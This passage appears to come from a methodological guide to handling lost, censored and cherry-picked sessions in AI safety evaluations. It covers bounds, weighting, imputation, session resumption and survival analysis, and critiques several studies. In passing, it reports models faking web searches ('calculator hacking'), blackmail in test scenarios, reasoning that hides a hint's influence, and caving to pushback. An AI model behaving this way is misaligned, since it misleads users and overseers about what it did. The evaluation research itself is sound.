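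Grading the partial transcripts could narrow the bounds further. Under the judge's instructions, a later safe reply doesn't cancel an earlier unsafe one, so a lost dialogue that already contained an unsafe reply counts as unsafe however it would have ended. If the judge found 60 such dialogues among the 262, the range at seven turns would shrink from 27.5–29.6% to 28.0–29.6%.

Bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing sessions, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) separates from sampling error. For example, the rise for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite from 48.59% at five turns to 51.06% at seven holds even in the worst case, though by only seven dialogues. But if the dialogues are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about −1 to +6 points, so chance could explain it.

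A best estimate is also worth reporting beside the bounds. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two data sets can produce the same bounds even when one contains clear evidence of an effect in some subgroup and the other contains none.

### Lee bounds for a difference between conditions

In 2009 the economist David Lee published a way to get narrower bounds on a difference between two groups. He wanted to know whether a job-training programme raised wages, but only people with jobs have wages. If the training helps more people into work, the employed people in the trained and untrained groups are no longer comparable.

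Lee compared only the cases whose outcome would be observed in either condition, which form one of the principal strata from drug trials. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that this requires monotonicity, meaning that a condition can push completion in only one direction. Any session that finishes in the condition with more losses would then also have finished in the other.

In *CompanionSafe*, 12,889 one-turn dialogues finished and 12,738 seven-turn dialogues did. Under monotonicity, the one-turn group contains 151 extra dialogues that would not have lasted seven turns. Nobody knows which they are, so the method removes the 151 that would matter most in each direction:

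- If all 151 were unsafe, the one-turn rate is (1,263 − 151)/12,738, or 8.7%.
- If all 151 were safe, it is 1,263/12,738, or 9.9%.

The seven-turn rate on the same basis is 28.1%, so the rise is between 18.2 and 19.4 percentage points, a range less than half as wide as the worst-case one. Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption here because a seven-turn dialogue has to complete its first turn before it can finish.

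The assumption is much less reasonable when comparing two system prompts, because a longer prompt might cause timeouts on some tasks and prevent the model from triggering a filter on others. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) warns that the assumption must hold for every individual, which can be a strong requirement even among people with the same recorded characteristics.

When monotonicity fails, the result can look far more certain than it should. In the earlier invented example, two conditions with the same true rate each lost 12% of their sessions. The same number of sessions finished in each condition, so the method removes none, and its upper and lower bounds both equal the false difference of 6.4 points.

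### Tipping-point analysis

In a tipping-point analysis, the researcher supposes that the behaviour occurred in a share q of the lost sessions, which makes the overall rate (k + qm)/n. The researcher then finds the values of q at which the conclusion would change and judges whether they are believable.

Neither Luna's rise nor MiMo V2.6 Pro's held up under worst-case bounds, but this method also shows how much the missing dialogues would have to differ to erase a rise. Luna had 65 unsafe dialogues at five turns and 69 at seven, with 22 and 21 lost. Its rise disappears if the lost five-turn dialogues include just four more unsafe ones than the lost seven-turn dialogues, such as five against one, which could easily have happened.

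MiMo had 108 unsafe dialogues at five turns and 126 at seven. Even if none of the 22 lost seven-turn dialogues were unsafe, this rise would disappear only if at least 18 of the 21 lost five-turn dialogues were. Only 8% of MiMo's finished five-turn dialogues were unsafe, and it is hard to see why the filter would remove mostly unsafe dialogues at five turns but only safe ones at seven. The missing dialogues are therefore a serious problem for Luna's rise but not for MiMo's, although sampling error alone could explain either one.

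The method's weakness is that researchers must judge which values of q are plausible, and those who like their result may dismiss every tipping point as implausible. Setting a plausible range for q before the first run helps, and evidence from other experiments can guide the choice. In *PowerBench*, truncated Swahili responses counted as refusals more than three times as often as the others, so a range that stops at twice the rate among finished sessions could be too narrow.

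### Weighting the sessions that finished

Inverse probability weighting gives a single estimate. If only half the sessions on hard tasks finish, each finished one counts double, so that it also stands in for one that was lost. With π(X) for the chance that a session with recorded features X finishes, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ Yᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the finished sessions. When X is just a few groups, π is the share of each group that finished. With many features, researchers usually estimate it with a regression.

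In this invented example, an agent attempts 500 easy and 500 hard tasks. If every session finished, it would solve 400 of the easy tasks and 150 of the hard ones, a success rate of 55%. In one case, the chance of losing a session depends only on the task's difficulty. In the other, hard sessions that are heading for failure are more likely to break off.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 500 | 500 |
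| Would be solved if all finished | 400 | 150 |
| Finished | 450 | 250 |
| Solved and finished, if loss depends only on difficulty | 360 | 75 |
| Solved and finished, if failing hard sessions break off more | 360 | 120 |

If loss depends only on difficulty, the success rate among finished sessions is 435/700, or 62%, which is too high because hard tasks are underrepresented. Weighting corrects this exactly:

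(360/0.9 + 75/0.5) / 1,000 = 55%

If failing sessions break off more, the same weights give

(360/0.9 + 120/0.5) / 1,000 = 64%

This estimate is closer than the 69% among finished sessions but still 9 points too high. The weights restore the balance between easy and hard tasks, but they can't correct for the fact that the finished hard sessions went better than the lost ones. As with any informative loss, the researcher couldn't detect this error from these records.

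Weighting also needs some finished sessions of every kind, because it can't make up for a kind that is missing entirely. Even when some remain, there may be too few to rely on. The token cap in *PowerBench* cut off 85% of one model's Swahili responses. If the researchers had dropped those and weighted the rest, each remaining response would have counted as nearly seven responses, and a few unusual ones could have changed the result substantially.

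### Filling in the missing outcomes

Multiple imputation starts from a statistical model, fitted to the finished sessions, that predicts the outcome from what the log contains. The researcher uses it to draw an outcome at random for each missing session and repeats the process perhaps 20 times, which gives 20 complete data sets and 20 estimates. Donald Rubin, who devised the method, also gave the rule for combining them. The final estimate is the average of the M separate ones, and its variance is

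T = W + (1 + 1/M) · B

where W is the average sampling variance within a data set and B is the variance between the estimates. A researcher who fills each gap only once has no B to add and will report too narrow a confidence interval.

Imputation makes it easy to use the part of a session that took place. In the hypothetical experiment with false claims, 14 sessions with the expert prompt had no outcome, and in 6 of them the model was wavering just before the break. Suppose that, among finished sessions in which the model had not yet endorsed the claim at that point, it later did so in 50% of those where it was wavering and 15% of the rest. The imputations would then average about 4 endorsements among the 14, for an overall rate of 25.3%. The standard error would grow slightly, from about 2.17 to 2.21 points.

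That small increase reflects the randomness of the draws, not the possibility that the lost sessions differed in unrecorded ways. Imputation bases its predictions on finished sessions, so it fails in the same circumstances as weighting. On the hard tasks above, it would fill in successes at the finished sessions' 48% rate and give the same wrong estimate, 64%.

Researchers can combine imputation with a tipping-point analysis by lowering the assumed success rate for the imputed sessions in steps. In that example, the estimate reaches the true 55% when the assumed rate among the lost hard sessions falls to 12%. Researchers can't tell from the data that 12% is the right value, but the steps show how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

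### Resuming a session from its saved turns

A medical researcher can't send a patient back to week four and watch the rest of the trial again. With a language model, something close to this is often possible. The researcher reloads the saved turns, restores whatever the model was working on and lets the session continue from the point where it broke off. Many continuations from the same point can then serve as imputations. If the behaviour occurs in a share pᵢ of the continuations of lost session i, the estimate is

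(k + Σ pᵢ) / n

where the sum runs over the lost sessions.

These imputations come from the model under study, not from a statistical model of the finished sessions, so the lost sessions don't have to resemble the finished ones. Whether a session is lost can depend on anything in its saved turns without biasing the result.

Resuming a session from its log can still bias the estimate if the turn that ended the session was never saved. Suppose an agent crashed its session by deleting a system file, and the log stops one turn earlier. A fresh continuation may not delete the file, so resuming would undercount deletions. Some continuations may also crash, and dropping those would reintroduce the original bias.

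Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) show in *Guessing Without Momentum* why a single continuation isn't enough to describe a session. They studied a model playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They restored the game board and the conversation at four points from failed plays, then let the model continue ten times from each point with a fixed token budget and no help. The model completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations. Based on the recorded endings alone, its estimated chance of success from those points would have been zero, though part of the contrast arises because the researchers deliberately chose failed plays.

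Even ten continuations give only a rough estimate for a single session. If five succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. An average over many lost sessions needs far fewer continuations per session. One continuation for each of the 262 dialogues lost at seven turns in *CompanionSafe* would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 0.1 points, if the continuations were faithful.

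The rates of rare behaviours are harder to estimate. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) examines how likely a model is to reproduce a given passage almost word for word. It warns that the share of sampled continuations that match the passage can be an unreliable estimate of this likelihood, even when one of them does match. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 continuations, a sample of 100 will usually contain no examples, and a single example would suggest a rate of 1 in 100, which is ten times too high.

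The estimate should use the average share of continuations that succeed, not the chance that at least one does. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reports that chance for five continuations because its aim is to show what an agent could achieve after going back to an earlier state. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would score 83% on that measure.

### What a faithful restart requires

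The model that continues a session has to be the same version that ran the original. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had 12 models continue from mistakes agents had made in earlier sessions. This is a fair way to compare how well models recover, but another model's continuation can't fill a gap in the original model's record.

The sampling settings should also match those of the original session, especially temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, repeated continuations are nearly identical, so running ten adds little. But if the original session also ran at zero, one continuation may come close to reproducing the lost turns. Limits should carry over too, so a session that had used 150 of its 200 steps resumes with 50.

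The model also needs exactly the context it had before, because it may react to changes. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier turns and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its usual preferences, and in that test it never denied writing its own text. Models often drifted back to their usual answer without mentioning the change, so an altered history can affect a model even when the model doesn't comment on it.

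Software can alter the conversation history without the researcher's knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that when Inspect reloaded saved messages, it added tags to GPT-5.2's turns, and these tags were visible only in the raw requests to the provider. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags when judging who had written the turns, and its judgements changed substantially without them.

Hidden reasoning is part of the context. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, gave the model the same questions with that reasoning cut off at different points, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. Restarting a session without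 the reasoning would lose this influence.

Writing a substitute for the missing reasoning is unlikely to restart a session faithfully. Macar and colleagues found that, in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere changed its decisions much less than sentences it had generated at that point. When a provider keeps the reasoning private, researchers can restart the session faithfully only if the provider lets them send the reasoning back in an unreadable form.

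The environment is often the hardest part to restore. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues regenerated the next reply in saved ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Their least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

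To find out why their forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations and compared the results with its real replies. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

They had more success restoring tools in coding sessions. A second model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these aids, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

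Restarts can also fail, which leaves data missing again. *SecondChance* checks tool outputs and stored data before the model acts. In one of its three environments, 15 candidate restarts failed this check and 38 went into the benchmark. Of the 5,748 restarted runs it analysed, 63 had no usable outcome, and Dokme and colleagues counted these as failed recoveries. Twelve of the 63 occurred because one model's message format couldn't represent several simultaneous tool calls, so whether a restart worked depended partly on what had happened earlier in the session.

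*Lost in Recovery* rebuilds a session by replaying its recorded actions. It tries up to three times and excludes cases where the replay still fails. Longer sessions have more steps at which a replay can go wrong, so this rule may exclude them more often than shorter ones.

Researchers can test their restarts on sessions whose endings they know. They cut some finished sessions at the turns where the lost ones broke off, resume them, and compare the new endings with the originals. If 25% of the original endings showed the behaviour but only 10% of the new ones do, something is wrong with the restart.

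### When resuming changes the question

When a power cut ends a session, a continuation shows what would probably have happened without the interruption. If a filter stopped the model or the model chose to leave, the session had already reached its real ending, so a continuation shows only what the model would have done without the filter or the exit.

In *CompanionSafe*, unusually, the filter acted on the simulated user. Human users have no such filter on what they write, so continuing the dialogue without it would be closer to what the experiment was meant to study. A different model could continue the dialogue, but it might press less hard. When Liao and colleagues compared four models in the user's role, the unsafe rate ranged from 5% with GPT-4o mini to 19% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Keeping Gemini and retrying until a message passes the filter would favour milder messages. The best option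 would be to use the same Gemini model with the filter off, if Google allowed it.

### Choosing a method

Worst-case bounds should come first because they take one line of arithmetic and may be enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the choice of estimation method depends on how many sessions are missing and why.

| Share lost | Suspected cause | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Too small to change the conclusion | Any | Rate among finished sessions, with worst-case bounds |
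| Up to about 20% | An outage or another cause unrelated to the session | Rate among finished sessions, weighted if some tasks or conditions lost more |
| Up to about 20% | Something recorded, such as task difficulty | Weighting or imputation, followed by a tipping-point analysis |
| Up to about 20% | Possibly the behaviour itself, and the sessions can be restored | Resume them many times, after testing the restart on finished sessions |
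| Up to about 20% | Possibly the behaviour itself, and they can't be restored | Tipping-point analysis, with Lee bounds for a difference if monotonicity is believable |
| More than about 20% | Anything except a known outage | Publish only the bounds, fix the cause and run the experiment again |

The 20% threshold is a rule of thumb, and a plan can set a stricter one. In the o3 run, 63% of the answers were missing, so any single estimate would have depended mostly on the assumptions.

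## Measuring behaviour turn by turn when sessions differ in length

The methods so far give each session one outcome. Many researchers also want to know whether a model's behaviour gets worse as a conversation goes on, so they plot how often it misbehaved at each turn. Each point is an average over the sessions still running at that turn, so later points cover fewer sessions than earlier ones, and often a different kind of session.

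### A trend that appears in no session

In an invented set of 1,000 sessions, half are calm and half are tense. In the calm sessions, the model misbehaves on 10% of turns, and each turn has a 30% chance of being the last. In the tense sessions, the model misbehaves on 40% of turns, and each turn has a 5% chance of being the last. These rates stay the same from turn to turn.

| Turn | Calm sessions still running | Tense sessions still running | Average rate of misbehaviour |
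|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 25% |
| 3 | 245 | 451 | 29% |
| 5 | 120 | 407 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 315 | 38% |

The average rises by 13 points because the calm sessions end sooner. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that long conversations make the model behave worse. If the tense sessions had ended sooner instead, the model would have seemed to improve.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a real case. The researchers gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or claimed its single marshmallow, which ended its session. Some agents could see what their peers did, and the researchers plotted the share of those peers that had already given in. For any one agent that share can only rise or stay level,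 yet in one plot the average fell. The researchers explain that agents that saw many peers give in were more likely to give in themselves, which removed them from the average.

Another trend in the study may have a similar cause. Among agents that claimed in the first six steps, 42.6% gave impulse or craving as the reason, compared with 16.0% of those that claimed in the last six. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that models have learned how people talk about self-control, or that the task mentions elapsed time more often later on. But each agent claims only once, so the early and late reasons come from different agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied a third of the reasons (4,545 of 13,780), tended to claim early, and gave impulse as the reason 47% of the time. Two models with a second wave of claims near the end, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, mentioned fatigue more than most. Part of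 the shift could therefore come from a change in which models were claiming. Comparing early and late claims by the same model with the same persona would show how much.

### Keeping the sessions comparable

One way to remove the false trend is to follow the same sessions throughout. Of the 1,000 invented sessions, 335 reach turn 10, and the rate among those is 38% at every turn. This figure describes only sessions that reach turn 10.

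This remedy creates its own bias when misbehaviour ends sessions. Suppose all sessions are alike, the model misbehaves on 20% of turns, and half of the turns with misbehaviour end the session. Sessions that reach turn 10 had no such ending earlier, so they show misbehaviour on only about 11% of their first nine turns, then on 20% at turn 10. The jump comes entirely from how the researcher picked the sessions. The ordinary average over the sessions still running at each turn would correctly show 20% throughout. A researcher therefore has to know why sessions end before choosing between the two charts.

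Printing the number of sessions under each point also helps. A reader who sees it fall from 1,000 to 335 knows that most sessions are missing from the later point, but not whether the remaining ones are unusual. To check, the researcher can compare the turn 1 rate in sessions that lasted with the rate in those that didn't. In the invented example, that rate was already 38% in the sessions that would reach turn 10 and 18% in the rest.

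The most reliable remedy is to choose each session's length at random before it starts. Ten-turn sessions then contain the same mix of conversations as two-turn sessions, as with the separate dialogues that *CompanionSafe* used for each length. This works only if the model can't tell how long the session will be.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that the length of a task can affect accuracy from the start. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. Zhao ran each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, keeping the first 24 steps the same. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version (87%) and 573 of 800 runs of the long one (72%). The prompt listed all the numbers in advance, so a longer chain meant a longer prompt, and Zhao traced most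 of the effect to the longer lists in a follow-up experiment. A chat whose messages arrive one at a time should not have this problem, unless something in the prompt reveals the planned length.

Zhao also had to decide how to score unfinished answers from a second model, gpt-oss-20b. At 96 steps, 69 of 800 runs gave no readable answer, 21 of them because they ran out of tokens. No other condition had more than 17 unreadable runs. Under all three scoring rules, the model was less accurate on the first 48 steps of the long version than on the same steps of the short one, but the size of the gap depended on the rule. Scoring the 69 runs as failures gave a gap of 31.5 points, dropping unreadable runs from both versions gave 27.0, and scoring the 69 as correct on those steps gave at least 22.8.

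### Counting sessions or counting turns

Pooling the turns of all sessions causes a different error. Suppose 90 sessions last two turns each and never show the behaviour, while 10 sessions last fifty turns each and show it on every turn. The behaviour occurs in 10% of sessions but on 74% of turns (500 of 680).

Both figures are correct. A company would use the 10% to know how many conversations go wrong, and the 74% to know how many replies a filter would have to catch. Drawing conclusions about sessions from randomly picked turns is a mistake, because a random turn is 25 times as likely to come from a given fifty-turn session as from a given two-turn one. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

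If N is the number of turns in a session and r is the share of them that show the behaviour, the rate over all turns is

E[Nr] / E[N] = E[r] + Cov(N, r) / E[N]

The two rates are equal only if a session's length is uncorrelated with its share of bad turns. In the example, dividing the covariance of length and share (4.32) by the average length (6.8 turns) gives 0.64, so the rate across all turns is 64 percentage points above the 10% average across sessions.

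Pooling turns also makes a result look more precise than it is. If the 680 turns were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 74% would run from 70% to 77%. But only ten sessions showed the behaviour, and an interval that treats each session as one unit runs from about 61% to 86%.

*One Battle After Another* reports both the rate over all turns and the average over dialogues. Its dialogues end after three failed turns in a row, so those that go well contribute more turns. GPT-5 followed every instruction on 72.91% of its turns, but its average over dialogues was 66.40%. All ten models scored 6 to 12 points higher when the turns were pooled. Mistral Large 3 scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick over turns (49.7% to 48.2%) but lower over dialogues (38.6% to 39.4%), although with 150 dialogues both gaps are too small to mean much.

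### Following each session until the first event

Survival analysis asks when a behaviour first occurs and uses each session for as long as it ran. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that the event happens at a given turn if it hasn't happened before. With T for the turn of the first event,

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The chance of getting past turn t without the event is the product of the chances of getting past each turn:

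S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier showed how to estimate this when some cases drop out. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the hazard at a turn is the number of sessions in which the event first happened at that turn, divided by the number that reached that turn without the event having happened earlier.

For example, the model misbehaves at turn 1 in 10 of 100 sessions. Another 20 sessions break off before turn 2, and the model misbehaves at turn 2 in 14 of the remaining 70. The hazard is 10/100, or 10%, at turn 1 and 14/70, or 20%, at turn 2.

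| Treatment of the 20 broken sessions | Calculation | Misbehaviour by turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Kaplan-Meier | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 | 28% |
| Drop them | 24 / 80 | 30% |
| Count them as misbehaving | 44 / 100 | 44% |

Dropping the 20 sessions gives too high a figure because all of them were safe at turn 1. Without them, the rate at turn 1 rises from 10% to 12.5%. Kaplan-Meier counts them at turn 1 and leaves them out at turn 2. This in effect assumes that 4 of the 20 would have misbehaved at turn 2, the same 20% as in the sessions that continued.

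The independent-censoring assumption is that, at every turn, sessions that break off face the same future risk as those that continue. A turn limit fixed in advance satisfies this assumption, but a safety filter that cuts off increasingly dark conversations does not. If half of the 20 broken sessions had been about to go wrong, the true figure would be 34%. The data can't rule this out, so it is worth reporting bounds of 24%, if none of them would have gone wrong, and 44%, if all of them would have.

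Recorded differences between sessions can also break the assumption, but the researcher can correct for them. In the calm and tense sessions from earlier, a single Kaplan-Meier estimate puts the chance of any misbehaviour by turn 5 at 74%, while the true figure if every session ran for five turns is 67%. The estimate is too high because calm sessions break off more often and it uses tense sessions to represent them. Separate estimates give 41% for calm sessions and 92% for tense ones, which average to the correct 67%.

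With many recorded features, researchers usually fit a discrete-time hazard model instead. This is a logistic regression with one row of data for each turn of each session, up to the first event or the end of the session:

log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = α(t) + βX

Each turn has its own baseline α(t), and β measures how a feature X, such as the system prompt, shifts the odds of the event. Censoring then has to be independent only among sessions with the same X.

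A hazard can still show a false trend. If none of the calm and tense sessions broke off, the hazard of a first misbehaviour would fall from 25% at turn 1 to 15% at turn 5, because the model misbehaves sooner in the tense sessions and they leave the count earlier. The sessions seemed to get worse in the first table and would now seem to get better, although the model's behaviour within each one never changes.

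### Endings that rule the behaviour out

Suppose the 20 sessions ended because the model left the conversation before misbehaving. It can no longer misbehave in those sessions, so statisticians call its leaving a competing event. The share of sessions in which the model misbehaves by turn 2 is then 24%. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 28% estimates what that share would be if the model couldn't leave, and this estimate is right only if the model would have misbehaved as often in the conversations it left as in the others.

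When some sessions crash and others end in a competing event, the researcher has to treat them differently. The chance of misbehaviour by turn t is the sum, over the turns up to t, of

(chance of reaching the turn with neither event) × (hazard of misbehaviour at that turn)

If the model left 10 of the 20 sessions and the other 10 crashed, this gives about 26%.

A system prompt that makes a model leave sooner can reduce the share of sessions with misbehaviour even if it slightly raises the hazard of misbehaviour, because the model has fewer turns in which to misbehave. Comparing two prompts therefore requires the hazard of misbehaviour, the hazard of leaving, and the share of sessions that ended in each way.

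### Survival studies of language models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measured how soon models abandon a correct answer under pressure. Nine models answered questions from a set of 700 and then faced up to eight follow-ups, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagrees. Li and colleagues treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations at the eighth follow-up if the model was still correct. They kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, which left 36,951 turns.

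The filter makes sense, since a model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave. But it leaves each model with a different set of questions. A stronger model keeps more of the hard ones and may abandon its correct answers to those more often. The analysis adjusts for four broad levels of difficulty, which probably removes only part of the problem. Comparing the models only on questions that all nine got right would remove it, but the result would cover mostly easy questions.

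Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change between one user message and the next made failure much more likely, multiplying the hazard by about 4.7 for GPT-4o. But a larger total change over the conversation seemed to make failure less likely. Length alone could produce this result, because the total can only grow with each turn, so conversations that go longer without failing accumulate more change. Medical statisticians call a similar error immortal time bias.

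The study uses two main types of statistical model. The accelerated failure time model predicts how long a conversation will last from a summary of the whole conversation, and it is open to this error if the summary covers only the turns before the failure. The Cox model avoids the error by comparing conversations at the same turn, and it also shows a protective effect. The effect may therefore be real, but the agreement between the two models is weaker support than Li and colleagues suggest.

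They prefer the accelerated failure time models because of their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened (0 is perfect). These and the Cox models both score about 0.12 in the first round. By the eighth, the Cox models score 0.45 and the accelerated failure time models between 0.00 and 0.06. A score of 0.00 would require predicting perfectly which of the 140 test conversations would fail and which 52 would still be correct at the end. It seems more likely that the scoring counted conversations censored at round eight as failures, or left them out. This treatment of the last round may explain much of the accelerated failure time models' advantage.

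Sessions ended more simply in the marshmallow study, where Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 sessions with eight models under 64 conditions. They treated agents that never claimed as censored at step 20. This limit was the same for every agent, so it could not depend on what an agent did. Only 15 sessions had no valid outcome. In their hazard model, the odds of claiming at any given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent with a child's persona as for one with an adult's. Requiring agents to use a self-questioning tool raised the odds by only 10%. The persona probably matters more at the start, because removing the personas mainly removed a burst of early claims, but the 8.65 figure is based on the assumption that it matters equally at every step.

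Some of the study's summary figures need care. The paper reports that agents claimed in 17.6% of sessions, but they did so in 14,025 sessions, which is 16.6%. The higher figure seems to be an equally weighted average of 512 combinations of model and condition. The paper also gives a median of about 17 steps to a claim among agents that claimed, which can't be right. Agents waited 16.47 steps on average, and about 82% waited to the end. If those waits count as 19 steps each, the agents that claimed waited fewer than five steps on average, too few for a median of 17. The median probably includes agents that never claimed.

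A stopping rule can also shape a survival curve. *One Battle After Another* reports that the number of active dialogues fell most steeply around turns 4 and 11, and interprets these drops as signs that the models could no longer keep track of the accumulating instructions. But a rule that ends a dialogue after three failures in a row produces an early drop on its own. If a model failed half its turns at random, 12.5% of its dialogues would end at turn 3, the earliest possible turn, and only 7% or 8% of the remaining dialogues would end at each later turn. The drop at turn 4 is therefore weak evidence that the models had lost track of the instructions, though the rule does not explain the drop at turn 11.

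In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) address censoring caused by the researcher's own budget. They count how many responses a model gives to the same prompt until one is unsafe. Ten samples will almost never reveal a one-in-a-million risk, so they calculate a lower bound on this count for each prompt. They set the bounds so that for 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes at or after the bound.

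To do this, they train a model to predict the bound from the prompt, then use a separate set of prompts to check how often the predictions are too high, and adjust them. For each prompt in this second set, they randomly choose whether to sample up to the predicted number of responses or none. Sampling fewer might not be enough to test the prediction, and sampling more would waste responses. They then apply inverse probability weighting, using selection probabilities that they set themselves and so don't have to estimate.

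The maximum number of responses sampled for a prompt may depend on the prompt but not on the responses seen so far. Suppose half of 100 similar prompts produce only harmless responses, while the other half produce a borderline response first and an unsafe one at the tenth attempt. If a researcher drops each prompt whose first response is harmless, every prompt sampled ten times will have produced an unsafe response, although the true share is half. Stopping at the first unsafe response is fine, because the number of attempts it took is then known.

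Davidov and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, using 99,442 sentence openings as prompts. A classifier checked the model's responses, about 30 million in total, for toxic language. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget. A simpler design, which set budgets without regard to the prompt, gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for the prompts with the highest bounds.

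### METR's human baselines and excluded runs

Failed attempts also affect the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR measures task lengths by timing professionals who attempt the tasks. In HCAST and RE-Bench, two of the task collections behind the original 2025 results, 286 of the professionals' 558 attempts succeeded, and METR used only those 286 to set the task lengths.

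The reason is that METR wants to measure how long a professional needs to complete a task successfully. A failed attempt has no completion time, but it does give a lower bound, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, while two others give up after four and six. The successes average 2.5 hours. Survival analysis that assumes the same chance of finishing in every hour would instead divide all 15 hours worked by the two successes, which gives an average of 7.5 hours.

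METR acknowledged in January 2026 that survival analysis would increase its estimates of task length. The models' time horizons would then increase too, since the tasks they solved would count as longer. If people failed more often on the longer tasks, the correction would also be larger for recent models than for older ones, and progress would look faster.

It is hard to say how much longer. Giving up is a form of censoring, but probably not an independent one, because people tend to give up when they are far from a solution. Someone who hands in a wrong answer after an hour isn't censored in the same sense, because the attempt is over. METR also counts models' failures in their success rates but leaves out people's failures. About half of the human attempts failed, so a model that completes half of the tasks of a given length may be doing about as well as the professionals did.

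Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks in October 2026, but took the human times as given and made no correction for failed attempts. They note that METR used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks that had no usable human time, in some cases because too few people succeeded. Their main finding is that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's success rate therefore changes little with task length in that range, and a small change in the data can change its horizon a lot. They do not discuss runs excluded because of errors.

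Zhao's study, from November 2026, does cover excluded runs. It examines whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Success rates drop more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would predict, so other analysts had concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the usual success curves can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, just as mixing calm and tense sessions produced a false fall in the hazard.

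Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Two runs both succeed 25% of the time if a model has a 50% chance on every task of some length, but 50% of the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if tasks of the same length were equally hard for it, so the differences in difficulty are large. After allowing for these differences, Zhao found signs of a rising risk in all five of the leading models in the first release of METR's data and in nine of the ten in the second.

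This analysis excludes runs marked in METR's data as having ended in a fatal error, assuming that such errors are unrelated to whether the agent would have succeeded. Zhao states this assumption but could not verify it, and it is doubtful for crashes that agents cause themselves. With those runs included, the result held for four of the five models in the first release and still for nine of the ten in the second, so the exclusion mattered little here.

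The source of the human times mattered far more. When Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, the result held for three of the five models in the first release and none of the ten in the second. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Zhao does not correct for failed human attempts. The finding that risk rises also depends on long tasks starting out no harder than short ones, which was not true of the arithmetic chains.

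## Choosing which transcripts to publish and judging those of others

Rates and hazards come from all the sessions in an experiment, but the public often sees only one transcript, which someone picked because it was striking. The other sessions are missing for those readers because the model did nothing as remarkable in them.

### What one transcript shows about frequency

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

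1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour in 0.1% of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 100 sessions, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A team that runs 3,000 sessions will therefore very probably have a transcript of it to publish. If the model showed the behaviour in 10% of sessions, the team would have about the same chance of getting a transcript after only 29 sessions, and the two transcripts could be identical.

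Readers need the number of sessions to judge how common a published case is. If it was the only one in 3,000 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from almost zero to 0.19%, compared with 0.1% to 17% if it was the only one in 30.

Researchers who find no cases can't conclude that the rate is zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which an empty result would still turn up 5% of the time:

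(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

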